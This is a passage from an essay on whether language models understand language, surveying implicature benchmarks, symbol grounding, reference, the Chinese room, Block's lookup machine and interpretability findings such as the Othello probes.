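On the 400 hardest items, OpenAI's o3 scored 67%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65% and GPT-5 scored 62%, compared with 88% for people. The way Arai and Ren chose the items probably exaggerates this gap. They chose the hard items partly because models and people disagreed about them, and they kept only items on which at least four of five people gave the same answer. If the human score comes from those same people, it could hardly have been below 80%. On the whole set of 819 items, GPT-4o, an older model, scored 82%.

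GPT-4o also wrote the scenes, each to suit a particular interpretation. On the hard items, people chose that interpretation only 27% of the time, so a model that recognised what the scene's writer intended would often have been marked wrong. In these cases the test measures whether a model agrees with readers, which is useful but different from recognising what a speaker intends.

All these tests put the model in the position of a hearer. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) compared fourteen models as hearers and speakers, though not on implicature in the usual sense. One of its tasks, in German, depended on pairs of words like "a" and "the". A speaker who says "a sun" instead of "the sun" suggests that there are several suns, by much the same reasoning as with "some" and "all". The models chose the missing word when tested as speakers, and judged whether a finished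 sentence was appropriate when tested as hearers.

| Percent correct | As hearer | As speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-14B | 98 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 92 | 67 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 86 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82 | 100 |

Sieker and Zarrieß emphasise that many models are better at judging word choices than at making them. This is true of most of the smaller models, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are better at making them. A model can evidently choose the right word without reliably recognising the wrong one, so neither test can replace the other.

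None of these studies included the strongest models of late 2026, but their results already rule out the general claim that language models miss what speakers imply. They also show that the ability varies widely between models and languages. Cao and colleagues found that the four models from Chinese developers did slightly better in Chinese than in English, while the other four scored 66% in English and 56% in Chinese.

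### Do hearers have to recognise an intention?

Grice thought that when a speaker means something, he intends the hearer to believe or do something, partly because she recognises that he intends it. If Esther invites Juan out and he answers "I have to work", then on this view she understands him only if she recognises what he wants her to think. A model might conclude that Juan isn't coming without recognising his intention, because its training text includes many exchanges in which someone answers an invitation this way and then doesn't come. If the model correctly answers "no" when asked whether Juan is coming, that doesn't show whether it recognised his intention or relied on this pattern.

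*DRInQ* rules out one possibility, that a model has learned only what "Have you done your homework?" usually conveys, because such a model would give the same answer in every scene. But the scenes contain words such as "sternly" and "panicked", and a model may have learned that stern parents are usually giving orders. The groceries example suggests that the models learned a similar association between "confidently" and insults.

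A speaker's knowledge often reveals more about their meaning than their tone does. Suppose the teacher has marked only half the exams when she says that some of the students passed. A listener who always infers "not all" from "some" will draw the wrong conclusion, because they haven't considered that she couldn't have said "all" even if it were true. In 2013, Goodman and Andreas Stuhlmüller found in experiments that people drew the "not all" conclusion much less readily when the speaker had seen only part of the evidence. The rational speech act model predicts this if its imaginary speaker is also uncertain.

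Some evidence suggests that models can describe what another person thinks but fail to act on it. Van Duijn and colleagues discuss a game in which two players each prefer a different option but gain only if they choose the same one. People usually settle into taking turns. GPT-4 could predict this pattern when asked, yet chose its own favourite in every round. It coordinated better when researchers had it predict the other player's move before choosing its own. GPT-4 is an old model, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model uses what it knows about a speaker's intentions in conversation just because it can answer questions about them correctly.

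People have the same weakness. In 2003 the psychologists Boaz Keysar, Shuhong Lin and Dale Barr had volunteers move objects around a set of shelves on another person's instructions. Each volunteer first hid an object, such as a roll of tape, in a paper bag, and knew the other person didn't know what was in it. When that person said "Move the tape", meaning a cassette in plain view, most volunteers reached for the bag at least once. They knew the speaker couldn't mean the hidden object, but didn't always use this knowledge.

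People don't always need to think about a speaker's intentions to understand what the speaker means. Someone who has heard "Could you pass the salt?" since childhood can pass it without thinking about why the speaker said it. That person relies on a custom and clearly understands the request, so it would be unreasonable to deny that a model understands it just because the model relies on a custom too.

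But the diner can also work out what a speaker means when custom is no guide. If a guest with his arm in a sling asks his neighbour "Could you pass the salt?", she passes it as usual. If his doctor asks him the same thing while testing the arm, he takes it as a question about his arm. People sometimes get such cases wrong, as Keysar's volunteers did, but they can usually correct themselves once they think about what the speaker knows and wants. A model that could do this across unfamiliar situations would have the part of the human ability that matters most here, even if it answered most everyday requests from habit.

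## Can a system that has met only text refer to things?

Someone who passes the salt at dinner has seen and tasted salt. A model trained only on text has processed the word "salt" in many sentences but has had no contact with salt itself. The question is whether the model's word refers to salt, that is, whether it stands for salt as the person's word does. Philosophers use "grounding" for whatever connects words to the things they stand for.

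### A dictionary with no way out

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, compared the difficulty to learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more Chinese characters. Harnad thought someone who already spoke another language might manage it by drawing on that language and their experience of the world, as code-breakers have with ancient scripts. He thought it would be impossible for someone learning a first language, even if they could study all of Chinese literature.

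Harnad was thinking of programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, as Winograd's and Schank's did. We can interpret their symbols as being about blocks or restaurants, but Harnad held that the meaning is in our heads, like the meaning of the words in a book. One of his examples was John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who doesn't know Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules.

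Harnad's solution starts with the senses. A learner sees many horses and gradually picks out the features that distinguish them from mules, giraffes and anything else they might be confused with. The learner then attaches the name "horse" to whatever has those features, and does the same for "stripes". These words can then be used to explain others, so someone who is told that a zebra is a horse with stripes could recognise a zebra at first sight. A dictionary becomes useful once enough of its words are connected to things outside it. Harnad suggested that neural networks might learn the distinguishing features.

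### The octopus and the coconut

Thirty years later, Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the problem to language models. They use "form" for anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning, for them, is a relation M that pairs expressions e with communicative intents i, which are what speakers want to achieve by using them. Understanding is getting from e to i. Their argument has three premises:

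1. Meaning relates form to something outside language.
2. A model trained only to predict text receives only form.
3. Form alone doesn't contain enough information to work out how it relates to anything else.

It follows that such a model can't learn meaning, however much text it gets.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

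Small talk goes well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B's attempt went. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B often wrote. A is satisfied, but only because she assumes that somebody meant something by it. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks. She begs for advice, but the octopus can't help.

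When Bender and Koller gave A's plea to GPT-2, a model from 2019, it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible advice about bears, which counts against the expectation that a system like the octopus would eventually reveal that it doesn't understand. A defender can reply that developers now train models on more than text, or that people have written a lot about bears, which the octopus never read. But Bender and Koller said that the amount of text makes no difference, so a defender who gives the second reply gives up part of their claim. They are still right that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut dropped into the sea.

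### Stamps, forces and water

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the first premise. "Justice" has meaning, but there is nothing to point at. "Perpetual motion machine" has meaning too, although no such machine could exist. Even "postage stamp" gets its meaning mainly from how stamps are connected with paying, letters and delivery, rather than from the stamps people have seen. We can imagine stamps of clear glass, stamps larger than a house, or stamps that intelligent ants make out of scent, and they would all be stamps because of those connections.

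Piantadosi and Hill argue that a word's meaning is mostly its conceptual role, its place among a thinker's other concepts. Most people who learn that force equals mass times acceleration can't say what any of the three ultimately is, but the equation still means something to them. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one part of a word's role, important for some words and not for others.

They also doubt the third premise, that form contains too little information. People's concepts influence what they write, so a learner may be able to infer the concepts from the writing, as physicists can infer gravity from the moon's movements. Some experiments support this. Researchers have matched word vectors from separate languages well enough to translate between them, without telling the program which words correspond. Others found that a model trained on text arranged colour words much as the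 colours themselves are arranged, and that a few examples linking words to colours were enough to line up the two.

Bender and Koller considered the translation results and wrote that if systems trained without matched translations became as accurate as those trained with them, this would show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Their position is consistent, but it makes it hard to see what a text-only system could do that would count as evidence against their view.

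The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a more serious difficulty for conceptual roles. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the rivers contain a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have made the same inferences with the word "water", yet they would have been talking about different liquids. So a word's role in a speaker's reasoning doesn't determine what it refers to.

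Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, because they don't claim that text gives a model everything. They point out that "water" meant something before anyone knew what water was made of, and that the discovery made the concept richer. In the same way, they say, the octopus has some parts of our concept of a coconut but lacks others, such as what a coconut looks like, which makes grounding a matter of degree.

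### How Luke refers to Peano

Luke, a logic student who has never heard of Peano, reads in a bad article that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. He texts the sentence to a friend. The sentence is false, because Gödel proved this, but Luke has still said something false about Peano. So his word "Peano" refers to Peano, even though the only thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. If ants happened to leave a trail in the sand that spelled the same sentence, they would not have said anything about anyone.

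Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use this example to argue that a speaker needs very little to refer to something. Luke belongs to a community of speakers whose use of the name goes back, person to person, to Peano. In other cases speakers rely on experts. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", they have made a false statement about beeches.

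Suppose a language model learns from the same article and produces the same sentence. Luke has no experience with Peano either, so the model's lack of it can't be what stops its word from referring. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore object to the second premise, that a model receives only form. The model receives words that people have used to refer to things, and those words have that history whether or not the model has access to it.

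This doesn't quite contradict Bender and Koller, who asked whether a model could learn how words relate to things. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether the model's words do relate to things, and a word can do so even if its user can't tell. They leave open whether the model itself refers to anyone.

Their argument depends on a model belonging to the community, which they admit they can't prove. To belong, a model may have to draw some of the usual inferences, for example that an elm is a tree, but models are good at that. It may also have to intend, at least implicitly, to use words as others do. They leave open whether models can have such intentions, and warn against demanding more of a model than of a small child.

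Their last example is Izzy, who has lived since birth in a chamber that cuts off his senses, with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. In time he writes fluent messages, including "Get me out of here!" and the sentence about Peano. Most people would say that Izzy refers to Peano. The example is a good answer to the view that reference requires sight and touch, but it's weaker support for the claim that models can refer, because Izzy is human and we readily assume that he means what he writes.

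### More than a single connection

A word's history doesn't explain how a model uses the word correctly. Rhee thinks referential profiles, his term for organised patterns of use, do explain it. He objects to picturing reference as a link between one word and one thing. We can't look into other people's heads, so we judge whether someone is referring to Paris by how sensibly they use the name and whether they accept corrections. One person's profile may include a childhood holiday and another's only a map, but they can still talk about the same city.

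In Rhee's account, Paris affects people, people write about it, their texts shape a model's parameters, and those parameters shape the model's answers. This chain gives the model a derivative kind of reference, which differs from the human kind because a model has no perceptions, memories or responsibility for what it says.

But a profile can't be enough by itself. Readers know Sherlock Holmes's address, distinguish him from Watson and correct each other about his cases, but his name refers to no real detective. "Paris" differs because there is a real city at the start of the chain. Rhee also reports a stricter proposal by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, who require that a model's internal states carry information about the world and have been selected for carrying it. Training that rewards correct answers comes closer to meeting the selection condition than training to predict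 text, which selects for likely continuations that may be false.

*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) uses Frege's narrower notion of sense. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense, because they present it differently. For Frege, a sense isn't private to one person, it can exist without a referent, and the senses of a sentence's parts determine the sense of the whole. Schüle finds that the vectors in a language model are similar in all three respects. He concludes that they may capture something like Frege's sense while lacking reference, at least of a direct kind.

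The comparison depends on how one reads Frege. Michael Dummett took a sense to be a means of determining what an expression refers to. A text-trained model partly has such a means, since it can tell you to look for the evening star in the west after sunset, but it can't look for the star itself.

Schüle also considers Bertrand Russell's distinction between knowing a thing by acquaintance, as you know a chair in front of you, and knowing it by description. A model without perception has no acquaintance with anything, so it can't know which chair "this chair" is. Russell thought descriptions ultimately rest on acquaintance, which leaves a text-only model in much the same position as Harnad's reader with the dictionary.

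### Are a model's outputs meaningless?

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models lack those intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye first argue that what a speaker's words mean depends on the speaker's intentions. In their example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would judge that Sita has said something false, although her sentence would be true if "bat" meant a cricket bat, so the word must mean what she intended. A speaker's intentions also determine whom "she" and "her" refer to in "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that, because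 any sound could have meant anything, speakers always need to intend to follow a particular set of conventions, such as those of Britain, where "boot" can mean part of a car, or those of Canada, where it can't.

These intentions needn't be conscious. It is enough that Sita's thought about the animal explains why she says "bat".

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for denying that language models produce meaningful text. A model splits text into pieces that often aren't words, and it represents "bat" by the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. It is trained to predict the next piece, and it usually picks that piece partly at random. Its answers seem meaningful, they argue, because readers pretend that a competent speaker wrote them. They call the meaning that readers supply "ersatz", but agree that people can learn a lot from it.

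The claim about "bat" is true only of the first stage of processing. As Schüle explains, later layers represent a word differently depending on the words around it, so "play" in "the children play" differs from "play" in "theatrical play". Researchers have also changed a model's answers in predictable ways by editing these representations, as McCoy and colleagues did with the polite economists. If an implicit intention is an internal representation that explains someone's choice of words, models have plausible candidates.

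Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that a pattern of numbers might stand for anything. They make this point about "and", whose logical rules also describe an electrical circuit that gives an output only when both its inputs are on. But a pattern of firing in a brain might also stand for anything. Something makes Sita's brain state a thought about bats, and they need to explain why nothing comparable could do the same for a model's state.

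Others have tried to explain the meaning of a model's outputs without appealing to the model's intentions. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argue that the outputs get their meaning in a way similar to a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, which has meaning although the copier intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a copier preserves a text, while a model composes new ones. They add that if English words had had quite different meanings but people had written exactly the same texts, the model would have turned out the same. That is true, but it is hard to imagine people writing the same texts in that case. They write that bats sleep upside down because bats do, and they would have written something else if "bat" had meant a teapot.

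Their objection to relying on history alone is better. Millions of people are called Muhammad. If a name in a model's output refers to whoever is the main source of the information associated with that name in its training data, then when a bank's chatbot tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score, it may be referring to Muhammad Ali. Something has to connect the name with this customer. It could be an intention, but it could also be the model's use of the conversation so far, which Rhee's profiles are meant to explain.

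### Its words and ours

Whether a model's words mean anything is a separate question from whether it understands ours. Suppose Sita overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in the window, and she doesn't know whether they mean the animal or the sports equipment. If she later reports, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window," Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that her report still means whatever the first speaker meant. So her words can have a meaning that she doesn't know. Conversely, someone who has lost the ability to speak or write may understand everything they hear.

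Mandelkern and Linzen's argument is therefore no evidence that a model understands. If they are right, a model can refer to Peano by name as easily as Luke can, and Luke knows almost nothing about him. But a model may still understand something even if its outputs are meaningless. Suppose a user writes that a bat has got into the attic and is squeaking, and the model recommends opening a window at dusk. The model has distinguished the animal from the cricket bat, which is some evidence that it understood the user's word, even if its advice has only ersatz meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would disagree because of what they say about a model's internal states, not because its outputs are meaningless.

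### Pictures, tools and robots

Many current models also process images and use other software, and Van Duijn and colleagues use "language model" broadly enough to include them. Bender and Koller did not claim that such systems couldn't learn meaning. They imagined training a model on English text and a huge set of photographs, without showing it which words go with which pictures, and then asking it how many dogs in a photograph are jumping. The model would fail because nothing in its training links "dog" to dogs. Captions supply that link, so the premise that training provides only form is false for a model trained on captioned photographs. Such a model also learns categories from examples and attaches names to them, much as Harnad proposed. Quine's doubt about rabbits and rabbit stages still applies to it, as it does to people.

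Captions give less evidence of what speakers intend. Bender and Koller cite a study in which toddlers learned a word from somebody who was attending to the same object, but not from somebody speaking from behind a screen. A model that learns from captions is more like the toddlers in the second situation, though conversations with users may give it some of that evidence.

Schüle adds that images still give a model only indirect access to the world, and that sentences need grounding most, because they are what can be true or false. A photograph of the field at Waterloo doesn't show who lost there. A model has to find that out from documents, as historians do.

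Tools make the biggest difference to Bender and Koller's argument about code, which seemed to be their strongest. They argued that a model trained only on Java programs could not learn to execute them, because a program's meaning is how it turns inputs into outputs, and the code alone doesn't show this. A model that runs programs during training and receives the results gets the information they said was missing. They conceded that some public code includes tests that list inputs with the correct outputs, but they thought developers would have to equip a model to recognise these.

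The same applies outside computing. A thermometer may send a model its reading as text, such as "14 °C", but that text changes with the weather. A search engine that returns an old article only gives the model more to read. Grounding therefore depends on how the world affects the input, not on whether the input is text. The timing of the input also matters. A model that first gets thermometer readings after its training can use them in an answer, but they played no part in how it learned the word "cold".

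Robots can act on things as well as receive information about them. Harnad thought that a robot able to do everything people do with words and objects would be grounded, though he added that it might still have no subjective experience of meaning.

Cameras affect Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument the least, because a model also turns images into vectors, and they could make the same argument about those vectors. Action is harder for them to dismiss. After a conversation about cricket, a robot might say "I'll fetch the bat" and come back from the shed with a cricket bat. If it found only the animal there, it would report that the bat was missing. Some state inside the robot would explain both what it said and what it looked for. On their own account, an implicit intention is a connection between an internal representation and behaviour, and the robot seems to have one.

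## Could a system answer correctly and still not understand?

Suppose the robot always fetches the right bat and never gives a foolish answer about cricket. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) argues that such a robot might still understand nothing. Searle was arguing against "strong AI", his name for the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things, and that its program also explains how people understand them. He did not object to using programs as tools for studying the mind.

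### The Chinese room

Searle's example was Schank's story programs. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt to a crisp and storms out without paying. Nothing in the story states whether he ate it, but people will say he didn't, and Schank's programs could give this kind of answer.

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him how to match the symbols by their shapes and which symbols to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions about the story. They call the rules a program and the symbols he hands back answers. He also answers questions about stories in English, and in time his answers in both languages are as good as a native speaker's. But he understands only the English stories. Searle concluded that a computer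 running the same program doesn't understand the Chinese stories either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

Some critics replied that understanding comes in degrees. Searle agreed, and said he understood French less well than English, and German less well than French. But he said he understood no Chinese at all, and that the computer understood nothing.

In 1990 he set out the argument as a series of premises:

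1. Programs are purely formal: they consist of operations on symbols identified by their shape.
2. Minds have contents: thoughts are about things.
3. Formal operations on symbols are not enough by themselves to produce contents.
4. Therefore, running a program is not enough by itself to produce a mind.

The room is Searle's evidence for premise 3. His argument concludes only that if a computer understands something, its program can't be the whole reason. Searle thought that machines can think, since "we are precisely such machines", and he allowed that Martians with a different chemistry might too.

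But Searle also claimed that a programmed computer in fact understands nothing, which the four steps don't establish. To support that claim, he relied on the further view that understanding is a biological product, like milk, and that only something with the same causal powers as a brain can produce it.

### Is the man the right place to look?

Researchers at Berkeley told Searle that the man is one part of a system that includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Rapaport (2007), in *How Helen Keller used syntactic semantics to escape from a Chinese Room*, supports this reply with a 1959 passage by the mathematician Hartley Rogers. Rogers described a man in a box who receives numbers through a slot, follows instructions and passes back the results. He considered the whole arrangement to be the computer and the man to be one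 of its components. The man's role is like that of a processor chip, which people don't expect to understand what it processes.

Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, without the room. The system would then be part of him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so Searle concluded that the system wouldn't either.

This assumes that a person can do whatever any part of them can, which is doubtful. Your brain works out how far away a cup is partly by comparing the images from your two eyes, even if you know no trigonometry. The philosopher David Cole added that one computer could simulate a Chinese speaker and a Korean speaker at the same time. If the two had different opinions and memories, neither could be identical to the computer, or to a man who had memorised both programs.

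Searle considered the idea that the man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He replied that the two are nothing alike, because the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He also objected that if a system understands whenever we can describe it as processing information, then a stomach also understands.

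Neither side has won this exchange. The man's ignorance doesn't show that the system doesn't understand. But the critics' main evidence that the system does understand is that it answers well, and the two sides disagree about whether that is enough.

It's also hard to trust our intuitions about a system like this. A language model with 70 billion parameters needs roughly 140 billion arithmetic steps to produce one word part. A man doing one step per second by hand would need about 4,400 years. Searle could reply that speed makes no difference in principle. He may be right, but we have no experience of anything like this process, so we can't be confident that it lacks what it seems to lack.

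### Cameras, water pipes and rain

Researchers at Yale suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Searle noted that they were conceding that manipulating symbols isn't enough, because they had added causal connections with the world. He didn't think those connections would produce understanding. If he were inside the robot, some of the Chinese symbols he received might come from the camera, and some he handed out might move the legs, but he would still only be matching shapes and wouldn't know he was steering a robot.

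Here too the man is only one component, so his ignorance doesn't show that the whole robot fails to understand. The camera and arms strengthen the case that the robot's symbols stand for things, as with the robot that fetches the bat. Whether the robot understands those symbols is a separate question, and Searle's critics need the systems reply to answer it.

Another reply from Berkeley and MIT was to simulate the brain of a Chinese speaker, neuron by neuron, while she reads a story and answers questions about it. Searle imagined a man running this simulation with water pipes, opening and closing valves that stand for the connections between her neurons. He found it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern in which her neurons fire but not the brain's power to produce understanding, just as a computer simulation of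 a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

Simulated rain doesn't make anything wet, as Searle points out, but a simulated pocket calculator really adds. The disagreement is over whether understanding is more like rain or more like addition, and Searle's examples don't settle that. In a comment published with his article, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined replacing your brain cells one by one with chips that respond in the same way. On Searle's view, you would probably go on talking exactly as you do now, but at some point you would stop meaning anything by it.

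Searle could accept this. But chemists can explain why a simulation of photosynthesis makes no sugar, while Searle couldn't say which property of neurons, apart from their pattern of activity, is necessary for understanding. This is the weakest part of his case. It gives little support to the claim that language models understand, though, since they aren't simulations of anybody's brain.

### Helen Keller at the pump

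Rapaport's main objection is to premise 3. Linguists often describe syntax as the relations among symbols, and semantics as the relations between symbols and the things they stand for. Rapaport argues that a thinker can have internal symbols for both words and things, with internal links between the two. These links are relations among symbols, so they are syntactic by definition, but they also serve as semantics. He calls this "syntactic semantics".

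The psychologist Stanislas Dehaene proposed that people represent numbers as words, written digits and positions on a mental line. The line gives the words and digits their interpretation, yet the brain represents all three in neurons.

On this theory, you understand one set of symbols by relating it to another that you already understand. Rapaport holds that this chain can't be endless, so it must end in a set of symbols that you understand just through their relations to each other.

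He thinks Helen Keller was once in something like a Chinese room. An illness left her deaf and blind at nineteen months. In March 1887, when she was six, her teacher Anne Sullivan began spelling words into her hand. Keller copied them in what she later called "monkey-like imitation". By the beginning of April she had learned 25 nouns and four verbs, and had used the letters "c-a", with a sign for eating, to ask for cake. But she mixed up "mug" and "milk", and Sullivan thought she had no idea what the spelling meant. On 5 April, Sullivan pumped water over one of Keller's hands while spelling "water" into the other. Keller suddenly grasped that things have names, and learned thirty new words within hours.

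Keller could already link spellings with things, so Rapaport asks what changed. He models the change in a program that stores knowledge as a network of concepts joined by labelled links. At first, a link labelled "name" joins the concept of water to the word "water". The program can use the link to choose a word, but it can't state anything about the link, because it can make statements only about concepts. Adding a concept for "name" lets the program state that "water" is the name of water. Rapaport thinks Keller made a similar addition to her own network.

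This is a plausible account of what Keller discovered at the pump, but it doesn't show that internal links are enough for understanding. She knew what water felt like and what cake tasted like before she had words for them, whereas Searle's man can connect his symbols only to other symbols. She had also spoken before her illness, and remembered "wah-wah" for water.

Rapaport replies that the feeling of water reached Keller only as activity in her nerves, which then became part of the same internal network as the words. If that was enough for her, similar signals could be enough for a computer. And if understanding also needs a relation to the water itself, a computer can have that too. Searle would accept that a computer can receive the signals but deny that it can do with them what a living brain does. So the two men disagree mainly about whether the structure of Keller's brain activity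 explains her understanding.

### A tape of every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) reached a conclusion weaker than Searle's but easier to defend. He imagined programmers listing every conversation that two parties could type in an hour in which at least one of them always replies sensibly. They might base the replies on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. A machine stores the list. When you type a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints the next line. After your next sentence, it searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

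Ned Block imagines a machine that could reply sensibly to anything you typed for an hour by looking up replies its programmers had stored in advance. He says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it made a clever pun, one of the programmers had already thought of it. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

Nobody could build this machine. Suppose that 10¹⁵ sentences of twenty words make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them. The number of possible strings is:

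(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

Ned Block imagines a machine that converses by looking up each reply in a stored list of every sensible conversation of a given length. The list would need far more entries than there are particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine only has to be conceivable, because he is attacking a definition. If intelligence were simply the capacity to give sensible replies, the machine would have to be intelligent, even though it only looks them up.

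Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, objects that the machine's use of language, not its internal workings, shows it to be unintelligent. Its use of language does have gaps. If you ask it the time, for instance, it can only give an answer that somebody recorded in advance. But Block also describes a robot that stores a response to every possible sequence of inputs from its senses, provided that each input is digital, like the dots in a newspaper photograph. This robot could read a clock, so its behaviour is harder to fault.

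Block's example shows that how a system produces its answers matters, but not that programs can't understand. Block expected that if people ever made an intelligent machine, they would give it general ways of learning and solving problems, and its intelligence would then be its own. He also thought it would be chauvinistic to deny that Martians were intelligent just because they processed information differently from us. He ruled out one method but admitted that he couldn't say exactly what a better one would need.

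### What a network might need to have inside

Language models can't work like Block's machine most of the time, because they don't have nearly enough room to store its list. But they do memorise some text, so a model's correct answer may still come from something like that list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to check this by identifying which calculations inside a network produce its answers.

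In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use this research to describe what a better method might look like. They start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected, and distinguish three grades of understanding by what a network has inside it.

| Grade | What the network connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
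| Conceptual | Different appearances of one thing | The Golden Gate Bridge |
| State of the world | Things and the facts about them | The position in a board game |
| Principled | Many facts, through one rule | Addition on a circle |

One example of a concept inside a model is the pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures. Researchers found that only the Golden Gate Bridge produced the pattern's strongest activity, which suggests that it did not represent bridges in general. Strengthening the pattern changed what the model wrote, which is evidence that the model uses it. In 2025, other researchers found a pattern that responds to descriptions of eyes, to the colon in the face ":)" and to computer code that draws eyes. A model that had learned only which words occur near "eye" would be unlikely to treat these alike.

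In Othello, players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc turns over any line of opposing discs that it traps, so a disc can change colour many times. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves. They excluded one of the four possible opening moves from the training games, but the model still predicted legal moves in games that began with it.

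Using probes, they could tell from the model's activations what was on each square, with an error rate as low as 1.7%. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that much simpler probes worked if they classified discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of "black" or "white". When either team altered what the activations indicated about a disc, the model predicted moves that were legal only on the altered board, so it was evidently using this information.

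The game requires a model to keep track of the whole board, because the next legal move may depend on any square. A model asked about only one box can answer without a full record of all the boxes, as CodeLlama apparently did.

Nanda and colleagues trained a tiny network to add numbers and start again from 0 after 112. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, and 126 − 113 = 13. The network first memorised the examples and did badly on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to get almost all of the new sums right. This happened only when the training included a penalty for large parameters, which favours compact solutions over long lists of memorised answers.

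The researchers worked out the method it had found. The network treats each number as an angle, so that adding two numbers means turning twice around a circle. It gives every possible answer c to the sum a + b a score:

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

The score is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer, which here is 13. With k = 1, the wrong answer 12 scores 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. With a larger k, such as 40, 12 scores −0.61, but some other wrong answers score well. The network combines about five values of k, and only 13 scores well on all of them. The network has replaced thousands of separate facts with this one rule.

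### Good methods among shortcuts

The Othello model and the adding network are far smaller and simpler than a modern language model. Beckmann and Queloz warn that large models contain a "motley mix" of good methods and shallow shortcuts, often used on the same problem at the same time. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku combined an estimate of about 92 with a separate calculation that the last digit is 5. Even the Othello model seemed to rely less on its record of the board near the end of a game, when simpler rules work nearly as well.

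A shortcut can also override a sound method. Two studies from 2025 found that language models have a mechanism that follows the logical form of a syllogism, but that other mechanisms, which respond to what the sentences are about, can outweigh it. For example, a model is more likely to accept the argument "all apples are edible fruits, all edible fruits are fruits, so all apples are fruits" than an equally valid argument that concludes "some apples are institutions."

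Also in 2025, Merullo and colleagues roughly separated the two kinds of mechanism by measuring how much small changes to different parts of a model worsened its predictions on average. Changes to parts that the model uses for many inputs have a larger effect than changes to parts it uses for only a few. Removing the parts used for few inputs greatly reduced the model's ability to recite text and answer factual questions from memory, but mostly preserved its logical reasoning and its ability to answer questions about a supplied text. This suggests that a model relies largely on general methods when it answers questions about a supplied passage.

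Beckmann and Queloz conclude that good answers alone don't show which kind of mechanism produced them. People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think people are better at overriding them and looking for one explanation that covers many cases. Most of their evidence comes from models from 2025 or earlier, so current models may rely on shortcuts to a different degree.

### What these findings can't settle

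Searle said that the Chinese subsystem knows only that one squiggle follows another. That describes Block's tape much better than it describes the Othello model, whose choice of move depends on an internal record of the board. Research of this kind can show whether a system has and uses such a record, and whether it has a general rule or a list of memorised cases. Such findings are a serious answer to the claim that language models only repeat likely sequences of words.

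These findings don't refute premise 3, because everything researchers have found in these networks is arithmetic that a patient man could do by hand. He could multiply the sines and cosines without knowing that he was adding, or update the Othello model's activations without knowing that there was a board.

Searle would also say that labels such as "eye" and "mine" come from the researchers. He held that any meaning a computer's symbols seem to have is in the minds of the people who program and use it. The experiments partly counter this objection, because the Othello model would respond to the altered record in the same way if nobody had ever labelled it. The record guides the model's moves without anyone's interpretation. Rapaport, and the theories that Beckmann and Queloz draw on, treat this kind of role as a large part of representing a disc. Searle would say that it is still only one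 formal step leading to the next. Finding more mechanisms of the same sort won't resolve this disagreement.

But we can't use Searle's argument to tell whether a model has followed a story or memorised the answers, because it implies that neither a network full of general principles nor Block's tape understands anything.

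## Does understanding a sentence require an experience of understanding?

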